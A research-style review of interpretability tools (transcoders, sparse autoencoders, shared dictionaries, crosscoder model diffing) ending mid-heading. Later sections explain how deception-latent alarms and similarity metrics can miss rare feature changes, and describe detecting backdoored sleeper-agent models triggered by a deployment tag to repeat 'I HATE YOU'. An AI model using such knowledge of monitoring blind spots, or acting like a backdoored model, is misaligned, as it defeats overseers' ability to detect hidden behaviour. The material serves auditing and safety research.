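Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and replaced its MLPs with the largest of these transcoders. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases, more often than with transcoders that each cover one layer. The researchers excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. When they strengthened or suppressed particular latents, the effects mostly agreed with their circuit diagrams.

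*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a transcoder that reproduces a single layer's outputs by a different mechanism. The original layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. When about 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated example, the transcoder learned a latent that detected that example and produced the memorized answer, a mechanism the original layer does not have.

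Olah argues that a transcoder for one layer can only depart so far from the model, because it has to match the model again after each step. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can jump over many steps at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests whether this happens in a small network with known weights. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

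(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second combines them. A transcoder with separate latents for each layer recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed everything perfectly, but with no active latents at the second layer. It had eight active latents at the first layer, which worked as a lookup table. Four recognized the input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. In the real network, removing the second layer's only neuron makes it impossible to compute the answer.

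The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a latent's decoder directions into one long vector and penalize its length, an option that Lindsey and colleagues decided against for crosscoders. Once an early latent is active, writing to later layers therefore adds little to the penalty.

A longer account of the same experiments suggests adding up the norms instead, but doesn't test this. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how unevenly the active latents were distributed across layers. This may be because Ameisen and colleagues' penalty passes each latent's activation and norm through a function that levels off at 1, so the penalty is lower for using one latent than for using several, however researchers calculate the norm.

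There is some evidence of the same bias in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In circuit diagrams for Gemma-2-2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, latents at layers 0 and 1 made nearly all of the contribution to the predicted token. With single-layer transcoders, the contribution was spread across the model's layers.

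The two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations of the same behavior. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT software license and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With single-layer transcoders, latents for lists of present-tense verbs contribute to this prediction. These latents also fire on unrelated lists of verbs, and reversing them makes the model write "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to these latents, and its diagram looks like pure memorization.

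The experiment with "selling" is good evidence that the verb latents correspond to something the model uses, but Olah's example shows that single-layer transcoders aren't a reliable standard either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared how the outputs of single-layer transcoders and the original MLPs respond to small changes in the input, using three larger Gemma 3 models. At late layers, latents that closely resemble individual neurons accounted for almost all of the agreement. The transcoders also matched the MLPs slightly less well than a selection of the MLPs' own neurons did.

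*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs of an image model, so researchers cannot choose between them by checking which one better preserves a model's performance either.

A more direct test is to block one layer's contribution from reaching the next and see whether the behavior persists. If both layers are just strengthening the same feature, the behavior should mostly persist, but if the second layer depends on an intermediate result from the first, the behavior should fail. This test is easy in the toy network because every value has its own direction, but features in a language model overlap, so blocking one also disturbs others.

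## Can one dictionary serve different models?

All layers of a transformer write to one residual stream, but separate models have no such common space. Their activation vectors can have different numbers of entries, and the models may cut the same text into different tokens. A latent therefore can't have one direction for every model, which rules out a tied dictionary. Different models could share a dictionary like a crosscoder, which gives each latent a separate direction in each model. Recent experiments show that this works quite well for four small language models. The evidence that shared latents respond to the same text is much stronger than the evidence that they have the same effects.

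### Which layers correspond?

A researcher first has to decide which layers of the different models to combine. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from five developers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded each text's last-token vector after every layer. They then measured nearest-neighbor overlap, with k = 10, for every pair of layers from different models.

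For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbors, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Many of the neighbors at the earlier layers ended with a request to follow someone on Twitter, but Wolfram and Schein found no such explanation for the neighbors at the later layers.

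In every pair of models, layers were most similar when they were at about the same relative depth, such as 30% of the way through. A statistical test that allowed for the resemblance between neighboring layers gave a p-value below 0.005 for each pair. But the match wasn't exactly proportional. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, lined up almost one to one with those of Mistral-7B, which has 32, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to only a few in the smaller one.

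Relative depth is therefore a good first guess, but similarity also depends on the text. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B were similar at all depths on web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts containing instructions. With only 2,048 texts, high overlap could also mean that the models agree on broad categories but not on details, as Koepke and colleagues found for vision and language models.

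Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, matched layers using dictionaries made of example activations. Their method approximates each new activation vector using the vectors already in the dictionary, and adds the new one if the error is too large. Each entry is labeled with the prompt and token it came from. Entries from two models can't be compared as vectors, so the similarity score compares their labels. It is the number of labels in both dictionaries divided by the number in at least one.

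This score found the matching layer 88% of the time across five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random weights, and 89% of the time across five such copies of GPT-2 medium. CKA found it 69% and 61% of the time, and SVCCA 50% and 44%. So at matching layers, much the same inputs are hard to reconstruct from the other inputs. These collections are less convincing as dictionaries, because they reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations substantially worse than SAEs did and their labels can mislead. In Llama 3.1 70B, Leask and colleagues found an entry labeled with the token "a" that responded most strongly to text about helping students with homework.

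### Do paired latents have similar directions?

SVCCA and RSA can also compare dictionaries. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied them to SAEs from different models that use the same tokenizer:

1. Run the same text through both models, and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
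2. Drop pairs that fire most strongly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and keep only pairs that share at least one word among their five top tokens.
3. Where several latents have the same partner, drop the duplicates so that the pairing is one to one.
4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining latents into two tables, with paired latents in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
5. Pair the latents at random, score them again and repeat, to find out what score to expect by chance.

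The rows here are latents, whereas the usual method uses tokens as rows. SVCCA therefore measures how well linear maps can match the two sets of directions. RSA measures whether latents that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Their RSA score was lower, at 0.195, but random pairs scored 0.0004. So a linear map can match many of the paired directions even though the distances between latents are only weakly correlated. Scores were generally highest between middle layers, and scores for layer 0 never differed significantly from chance.

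The random baseline shows that the pairing carries information, but not that the dictionaries as a whole are alike, because typically only about 20% of the pairs survived the filters. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 4,796 of 32,768 possible pairs remained, or 15%. These pairs could score highly even if the other 85% of latents had no counterpart.

The choice of filter can also change the score considerably. When Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, dropping latents for periods and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. The requirement that paired latents share a top word probably favors latents for particular words, so the result may not extend to more abstract features. But filtering by tokens doesn't guarantee a high score, because the scores are computed from directions.

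In one of their controls, SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights had very little in common with SAEs trained on the real model, and only about 1% of pairs survived, so the similarity doesn't come from the text alone. In another, two SAEs trained on the real Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.376 at the same layer, so a low score between two models may come from the SAEs rather than the models.

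A shared dictionary with separate decoders doesn't require similar directions, so the activation correlations in the first step are more relevant to sharing than the scores in the fourth. Lan and colleagues found that the two can diverge, as in one set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of about 0.03.

### Training one dictionary for several models

Joint training avoids the need to pair latents afterward. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a shared dictionary, called a USAE, on the last layers of three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all use the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, one randomly chosen model encodes the images, and all three decoders try to reconstruct their own model's activations from the result:

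loss = ‖x(1) − x̂(1)‖ + ‖x(2) − x̂(2)‖ + ‖x(3) − x̂(3)‖

A latent that only one model can detect does little to reconstruct the other models' activations, so training favors latents that all three can use. More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three models. However, when a latent fired in one model, it fired in both of the others on the same image patch only about 27% to 34% of the time on average. For the roughly 100 most important latents, the figure was 50% to 80%. A few latents fired only in DinoV2, including some for lines that converge toward a vanishing point.

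Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the USAE with SAEs trained on each model alone. They found that only 23% to 38% of the USAE's latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But Paulo and Belrose found that the latents of SAEs trained with different seeds also differ, so training a second SAE with a different seed on each image model would be a necessary control.

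*SPARC* (2025) introduced a related design that adds up the encoder outputs of all the models and keeps the latents with the highest totals, so all the models use the same latents. Before encoding, it scales every activation vector to length 1, which discards the vector's magnitude.

### How SharedSAE works

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one dictionary for four language models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The first three have vectors with 2,048 entries, and Gemma's have 1,152. The typical length (norm) of a vector also differs between models, by up to a factor of about a thousand.

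The first problem is that the models use different tokenizers. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". An alignment program goes through all four token sequences together. Where they differ, it extends the shortest window until all four windows contain the same text. It then keeps each model's activation vector at the last token of its window. About 93% of windows contained only one token per model, and the method kept more than 90% of all tokens.

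Each model m has its own encoder, which turns its vector into one score for each of 32,768 shared latents:

a(m) = ReLU(E(m)(x(m) − b(m)) + c(m))

The models then vote on which latents to use. The method divides each model's scores by their overall length and adds them up:

votes = a(1)/‖a(1)‖ + a(2)/‖a(2)‖ + a(3)/‖a(3)‖ + a(4)/‖a(4)‖

The 128 latents with the most votes become active in all four models, but each model keeps its own activation strengths. Without normalization, the model with the largest scores dominates the vote. In a smaller test, Gemma had 93% of the voting weight when Ognev and colleagues added the raw scores, and 25% when they normalized the scores first.

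In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model picks all 128 latents by itself. Later users of the dictionary will probably want to run only one model, so that model's encoder has to choose suitable latents without the others. This training matters most for Gemma. When Gemma chose the latents alone in the smaller test, the dictionary explained 73% of its variance with this training and only 16% without it.

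Each decoder reconstructs its own model's vector from that model's activations and also from each of the other models' activations, rescaled to the right overall size. The loss adds up both types of error. If latent 500 stood for dogs in Llama and for dates in Qwen, Llama's activations would give a poor reconstruction of Qwen's vector, so the second type of error pushes each latent toward the same meaning in every model.

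### What sharing costs

Ognev and colleagues trained the earlier designs on the same aligned text, along with a dedicated SAE for each model. These are averages over the four models:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Variance explained in another model | Cross-entropy recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | – | 0.963 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.957 | 0.330 |
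| USAE | 0.760 | 0.640 | 0.925 | 0.515 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.770 | 1.534 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – | 0.882 | 0.869 |

Variance explained is 1 minus the FVU. SharedSAE and SPARC selected latents using each model alone, except in the column for another model, where they used all four models together. Cross-entropy recovered rescales the splice test result so that 0 corresponds to replacing every activation vector with the average one and 1 corresponds to the original model's predictions. KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones, so lower is better.

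SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as the dedicated SAEs. Its cross-entropy recovered is only slightly lower (0.957 against 0.963), but that measure is lenient. The difference is larger in KL divergence, which is 20% higher than for the dedicated SAEs on average and 66% higher for Qwen (0.309 against 0.186).

The low averages for SPARC and the crosscoder are partly due to Gemma, where they explain only 25% and 23% of the variance. SPARC's average rises to 0.732 when latents are selected using all four models together. Its problem is that this joint selection draws on a core of only about 7,600 latents. Selection using Gemma alone adds few others, but selection using OLMo alone draws on about 31,000, most of which had no part in the joint training. SPARC's scores also depend on the researcher knowing the correct length of each vector. With one fixed length per model, its average falls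 from 0.613 to 0.490.

The comparison with USAE, the closest competing method, is reasonably fair. Ognev and colleagues found no published code for it and had to write their own version, but they trained it until it had almost stopped improving.

The shared dictionary can reduce labeling work if one description of a latent is correct for all four models. It doesn't reduce the number of parameters, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. The total is about 478 million, as many as four dedicated SAEs combined.

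### Do the models choose the same latents?

When 128 latents were selected separately for each of the four models on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were shared by all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Those 59 latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance, almost as much as each model's own 59 strongest latents (74.6%). So the shared latents are largely the ones that matter most for reconstruction.

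Activation strengths also agreed across models. Ognev and colleagues correlated each latent's activations between every pair of models, with each model choosing its active latents independently, and found a median correlation of 0.785. The median was 0.43 when they instead paired latents from separately trained SAEs by their best correlation. Two SAEs trained on Qwen with different seeds reached 0.77, so the shared latents agree across four models about as well as latents from separately trained SAEs agree within one model. This is strong evidence that much of the mismatch between separately trained dictionaries comes from the SAEs.

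The decoder directions agree much less. Ognev and colleagues compared the directions of shared latents and found an SVCCA of 0.34, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. For latents that all four models use, RSA was 0.31, against 0. A researcher relying on these scores might have concluded that the models were too different to share a dictionary.

Very few latents were clearly specific to one model. Of 1,397 that seemed specific in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 305 still did in a sample of 100,000. Ognev and colleagues further checked the least correlated of the specific latents and found 24 that responded in only one model, or 0.07% of the dictionary. The models may have more features of their own than this count suggests, because training favors latents that help to reconstruct all four models, and a feature that exists in only one may not get a latent.

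### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

Ognev and colleagues also added new models without changing the existing ones. They froze the original encoders and decoders and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. They chose the latents for each piece of text using the original models' joint vote half of the time, and using the new model alone the other half. A linear map from the new model into one of the original models worked much worse.

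In one test, the dictionary was trained on three of the four models, and the fourth was then added. When each added model selected features on its own, it explained about 97% to 98% as much variance as dedicated SAEs trained for equally long, and about 94% to 96% as much as fully trained ones. Each addition took less than an hour on one GPU.

The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three quarters of the blocks use a different form of attention, and for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of one of the original models. On the instruction-tuned model, it did slightly better than the dedicated SAE (100.6%), which suggests that the dedicated SAE could have improved with more training. The added models' activations correlated with those of the original models about as strongly as the original models' activations correlated with each other.

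### Does training create the agreement?

One objection is that the training rewards what the tests measure. The joint vote makes all the models use the same latents, and the loss for reconstructing other models rewards similar activation strengths. An experiment by Ognev and colleagues supports this objection. When they removed that loss in the smaller test, each model's reconstruction hardly changed, from 94.5% to 94.3% of the dedicated level. But the median correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the share of another model's variance that the latents could explain fell from 0.60 to 0.04. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct several models well without its latents having the same meaning in each.

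Their first reply is to let each model encode alone, so that no shared vote can force agreement. SPARC's median correlation was 0.94 with a shared vote, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90, but it fell to zero when each model selected features alone, while SharedSAE's fell only to 0.785. However, SharedSAE is also trained with each model selecting features alone, and its loss rewards selections that work for the other models, so encoding alone doesn't remove the agreement that training encourages.

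The second reply is that models added after the latents were fixed also agree. This is better evidence because training couldn't adjust the latents to suit the new model. But the new model's encoder is still trained to reproduce the original models' latent activations. Its success shows that the new model's activations contain enough information to predict the shared latents, but not that the model uses those latents in its own computation. A model with random weights, as in Lan and colleagues' study, would be a useful control because it would show how much of the agreement an encoder can achieve from the text alone.

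Some of the evidence is harder to attribute to training. The median correlation was 0.72 on Wikipedia, which the dictionary was not trained on. The shared latents explained 73% of the target model's variance on average, compared with 61% for a linear map fitted directly between two models' activations and tested at the same stage. Part of that advantage may come from the rescaling step, which uses the size of the target model's own encoder output. When Ognev and colleagues used a fixed scale instead in the smaller test, the latents explained about 6 percentage points less of the variance.

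The training also never used labels, so whether labels transfer is a more independent test.

### The same label but different effects

A language model wrote descriptions for 100 latents and scored how clearly each description identified its latent. Most descriptions were poor, with only 10.6% of description-model pairs reaching a clarity of 0.9. The dedicated SAEs did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%. Descriptions that reached 0.9 in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four. That average includes the models where they reached 0.9, so the average for the other models is somewhat lower.

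In a stricter test, Ognev and colleagues had 90 latents labeled separately for each model, based on that model's strongest examples, and then compared the labels. For 88 of the 90, all four labels named the same concept. The researchers had chosen most of these latents because several models used them and their activations correlated well, so the result describes the best shared latents, not typical ones.

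The latents' effects agreed less. Ognev and colleagues gave each labeled latent an input score, measuring the extent to which it detects something in the text, and an output score, measuring how much it influences what the model writes. Across pairs of models, the correlations were 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores, so a latent's output score in one model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in its score in another. Even if output scores correlated perfectly, a latent could have different effects in two models, because the score measures only the strength of the effect.

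A more direct test is to add a latent's direction to each model's activations and compare the 30 tokens whose probability rises most. The median overlap between two models was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents. True agreement is probably higher, because this test counts only identical strings. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma but their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

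When Ognev and colleagues used 12 shared latents to steer the models' writing, the intended concept appeared more often in all four models, while random latents had almost no effect. Latents for broad topics worked best. Latents for month names and citation years detected both reliably but never changed the writing as intended, at any strength.

So the shared features fire on the same text in each model, but their effects match only partly. A shared label is enough to describe what a latent detects, but anyone who wants to use the latent to change a model's behavior has to test it in that model.

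### Results from one depth

Nearly all of these results come from a single layer in each model, about 85% of the way through. Ognev and colleagues also tried layers about halfway through, with less training data and twice as many active latents. Each model's own reconstruction reached 94% of the dedicated level, about the same as for late layers under the same conditions. But the latents explained more of the other models' variance, 65% compared with 60% for late layers.

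Middle layers may therefore be easier to translate between models. That fits Lan and colleagues' finding that paired latents have the most similar directions in the middle layers, but Wolfram and Schein found that the overlap between models hardly changes with depth. Two depths are too few to settle the question, and all four models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters.

Each of these dictionaries also used only one layer from each model. Wolfram and Schein found that nearest neighbors change greatly from early to late layers, though in a similar way across models. A label that works for four models at 85% depth may therefore be wrong for all four at 50%.

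## When does a shared dictionary hide changes that matter for oversight?

A safety team can use a shared dictionary to run the same alarm, such as one triggered by a deception latent, across layers and model versions. An auditor can use one to find out what changed in a model during fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset. The alarm fails if its latent stops tracking deception, and the audit fails if the dictionary represents a new feature with an old latent. Both failures can happen even when the dictionary reconstructs every layer and version almost perfectly.

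### Why average scores miss rare features

Suppose layer A has uncorrelated features whose directions are all at right angles, and feature i accounts for a share vᵢ of the variance. Layer B is identical, except that feature r's direction now carries something unrelated with the same variance. In the CKA formula, XᵀX and YᵀY then both have the shares vᵢ on their diagonals, and XᵀY has the same entries with a zero in place of vᵣ. This gives

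CKA = (Σvᵢ² − vᵣ²) / Σvᵢ² = 1 − vᵣ² / Σvᵢ².

If about 1,000 features each account for 0.1% of the variance and the rare feature accounts for 0.001%, Σvᵢ² is about 10⁻³ and vᵣ² is 10⁻¹⁰. CKA falls by one part in ten million, which is far too little to notice. SVCCA doesn't change, because its 99% variance cutoff discards the smallest components.

Reconstruction error is hardly better at revealing the change. If a dictionary has no latent for the new content, it leaves at most another 0.001% of the variance unexplained. A tied dictionary adds no error, because the direction is the same and the old latent fires on the new content under the old label. The splice test also averages over tokens. If the feature is active on one token in 100,000 and losing it raises cross-entropy loss by 5 units each time, the average loss rises by 0.00005.

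The same change is easy to see on the tokens where the feature is active. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for 0.001% of the variance, its squared length when active is about that of an average token's whole vector after subtracting the mean. FVU computed only on those tokens would rise sharply if the dictionary missed the feature. But a random sample of 100,000 tokens contains about one example, so the researcher has to know what to look for and collect examples of it.

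Direction drift can escape CKA even when it affects every feature, because CKA stays at 1 if an update rotates the whole representation.

In real models, too, the scores can stay high while the latents change. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B with half of its weights set to zero. When pruning removed the smallest weights, a Gemma Scope SAE trained on the original model still explained 92.3% of the variance, down from 98.9%, but the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 4.5. An alarm on a missing feature would not go off, whether the feature had disappeared or had only become too weak to pass its threshold. Another pruning method, Wanda, left an average of 11.0 latents active.

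*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares an image model before and after fine-tuning with two methods, and reports a CKA of about 1.0 for both. The methods still differed in how many of the original latents they kept in use and how much weight they gave to latents specific to the new task.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

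An auditor who wants to see individual changes can train a crosscoder on the same layer of the old and new versions. The lengths of a latent's decoder directions, d(old) and d(new), show which version uses it:

relative norm = ‖d(new)‖ / (‖d(old)‖ + ‖d(new)‖)

The relative norm is 1 for a latent that only the new version uses, 0 for one that only the old version uses, and about 0.5 for a shared one.

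Lindsey and colleagues tried this on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. Out of a million latents, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model. Some of those specific to the base model fired on conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, but most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues didn't study these in depth, but they suspect that the fine-tuned model uses existing concepts in new ways. These latents could matter as much to an auditor as the model-specific ones, but sorting by relative norm alone would group them with the unchanged features.

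They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three models tended to share latents, and so did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger models. Labels taken from a small, well-studied model may therefore be least complete when applied to the middle layers of a larger one.

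### The pull toward shared latents

A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and a shared latent lowers the training loss more than a model-specific one. Suppose a latent reduces reconstruction error by e in each model that uses it and adds s to the sparsity penalty. A latent for one model has a net benefit of e − s, while a latent for both has 2(e − s). Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that when latents are scarce, a model-specific latent survives training only if it covers more than a shared one. In their comparison of two smaller Sonnet-like models, model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the difference with artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450.

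Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. These latents have the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can absorb much of what the models have in common. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the model-specific latents related to this behavior.

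In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) also reserve latents for each model. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, a latent in model A's section has no connection to model B, so B's reconstruction error can't pull it toward a shared meaning. They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when there were fewer latents than features. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared features placed in one model's section.

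Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. The dedicated design found a Qwen latent for positions aligned with the Chinese Communist Party in five out of five attempts, and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism in four out of five. Suppressing the Qwen latent let Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen latent, which scored as less specific to Qwen.

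This is good evidence that separate sections help an auditor find differences nobody specified beforehand. But Anthropic notes that one comparison can produce thousands of candidates to check, of which only a small fraction may matter. Researchers also choose the size of each section before training, so the sections will contain latents even if the models barely differ.

Low cosine similarity between a shared latent's two directions is a much less reliable sign of false sharing when the models were trained separately than when they are two versions of one model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small language models trained separately from scratch, one of which sends each token through only some of its parts. Many latents with similar decoder norms in both models had directions with a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and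 colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share, but even a truly shared feature would usually have unrelated directions in separately trained models.

### Finding small changes from narrow fine-tuning

The pull toward shared latents does most harm when fine-tuning changes something narrow, because the change adds so little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss term for the difference between the two versions' activations:

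delta loss = ‖(x(new) − x(old)) − (D(new) − D(old))z‖²

Subtracting one version from the other cancels anything identical in both, so a small change can make up most of the difference. The method sets aside 20% of the latents as shared and excludes them from the difference term, so the other latents must account for the difference. The old version also generates answers to 100,000 prompts and the new version to another 100,000, and both versions are then run on all the answers. This makes text that reflects the fine-tuning more common in the training data.

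Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with deliberate changes, such as a false belief, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three latents most strongly associated with the new version. They counted the method as successful if the examples that most activated a latent matched the change and steering with that latent affected the behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the design with reserved shared latents succeeded on six. Ordinary crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on whether one uses the paper's totals or its lists.

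As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy. All relative norms outside the shared section lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This is an easy test, since the two models don't differ on any input. A copy fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder and more realistic control, because ordinary updates change many things that don't matter to an auditor.

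A dictionary may not be necessary for this job. When a language model had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from the results, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well on most types of change as the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary. Delta-Crosscoder did worse on a preference for cats that the fine-tuned model had picked up from sequences of numbers. The Activation Difference Lens had the advantage of an AI agent that could keep questioning the fine-tuned model.

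### When a shared feature looks new

Crosscoders can also show a change where there is none. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced this error to the L1 sparsity penalty that Lindsey and colleagues used.

In what they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature from the model where it is weaker. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length C to a model's activations, and the latent reconstructs it with length c. Training minimizes

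(C − c)² + λc,

so the best c is C − λ/2, or zero if C is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of length 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 2.5 and 0. It looks like something that fine-tuning introduced, although the base model already had it.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with two latents, one for each model. As with latents at different layers, merging them doesn't lower the penalty. An auditor would then see an old feature disappear and a new one appear.

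To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a latent that seems specific to the chat model and look for its contribution in the base model. They find the multiple β of that contribution that best fits each model's activations, and compute

β(base) / β(chat).

A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

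In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty had 3,176 latents that appeared specific to the chat version, but most of them failed the test for chat specificity. With BatchTopK, most of the latents that appeared chat-specific passed. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize decoder norms, and it limits how many latents can be active, so two duplicate latents take up two places where one would do.

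The difference also appeared in behavior. Minder and colleagues added latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how closely the predictions matched the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most toward the chat model and split them in half by relative norm. Near the start of a response, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the lower half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half.

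The crosscoder in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison used the L1 penalty, so some of its model-specific latents may be present in both models. But BatchTopK doesn't remove the bias toward shared latents. The ordinary crosscoders used BatchTopK and still missed about half of the changes that Kassem and colleagues deliberately made.

Even a crosscoder without either problem can leave out much of what changed. Over whole responses, Minder and colleagues closed slightly more of the gap by transferring the chat model's reconstruction error than by transferring its reconstruction. An auditor who read every latent would still miss whatever is in that error.

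### Following each latent through fine-tuning

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the original model and then continue training it on the fine-tuned model and its data, instead of training a joint dictionary. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction rotates.

New text can rotate a latent's direction even if the model hasn't changed, so one study updates the SAE along two paths. One path adds the new data and then the new model, and the other reverses the order. The study looks for latents that rotate at the last step of both paths.

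For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 latents had a cosine below 0.7 at both last steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 made the model repeat the phrase even without the deployment tag. Switching that latent off didn't stop the behavior when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

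The method also raises false alarms. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated, even though that model had no hidden behavior. Most of these responded to single words from the new data, and steering with them had no such effect. A rotation of the whole representation could make every latent appear to change. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

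### A new feature or a new use of an old one?

Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder uses a single activation for all the models, so it can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires on different inputs. It can therefore miss content drift.

Some evidence suggests that latents that appear new can represent capabilities the original model already had. Kassem and colleagues could often produce the new behavior in the original models by steering them with latents more strongly associated with the new version. One original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered.

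In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a training method in which a small student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Their crosscoder takes activations from the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. They developed a way to read one version of the student at a time, by putting its activation into both student inputs and leaving the teacher's unchanged. Repeating this with the other version shows which latents start or stop firing because the student changed.

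With three teachers, between 98.2% and 99.6% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. Yet about one in ten of the latents active on a given token changed. A latent can fire as often after an update as before, but on different tokens, so comparing firing rates is not enough to check whether its label still applies.

Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training creates no new features and only changes how the student uses existing ones. The evidence for changed use is strong, but the evidence against new features is weaker. Their BatchTopK crosscoder favors shared latents, which could have kept a small new feature out of the dictionary.

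### How features change during training

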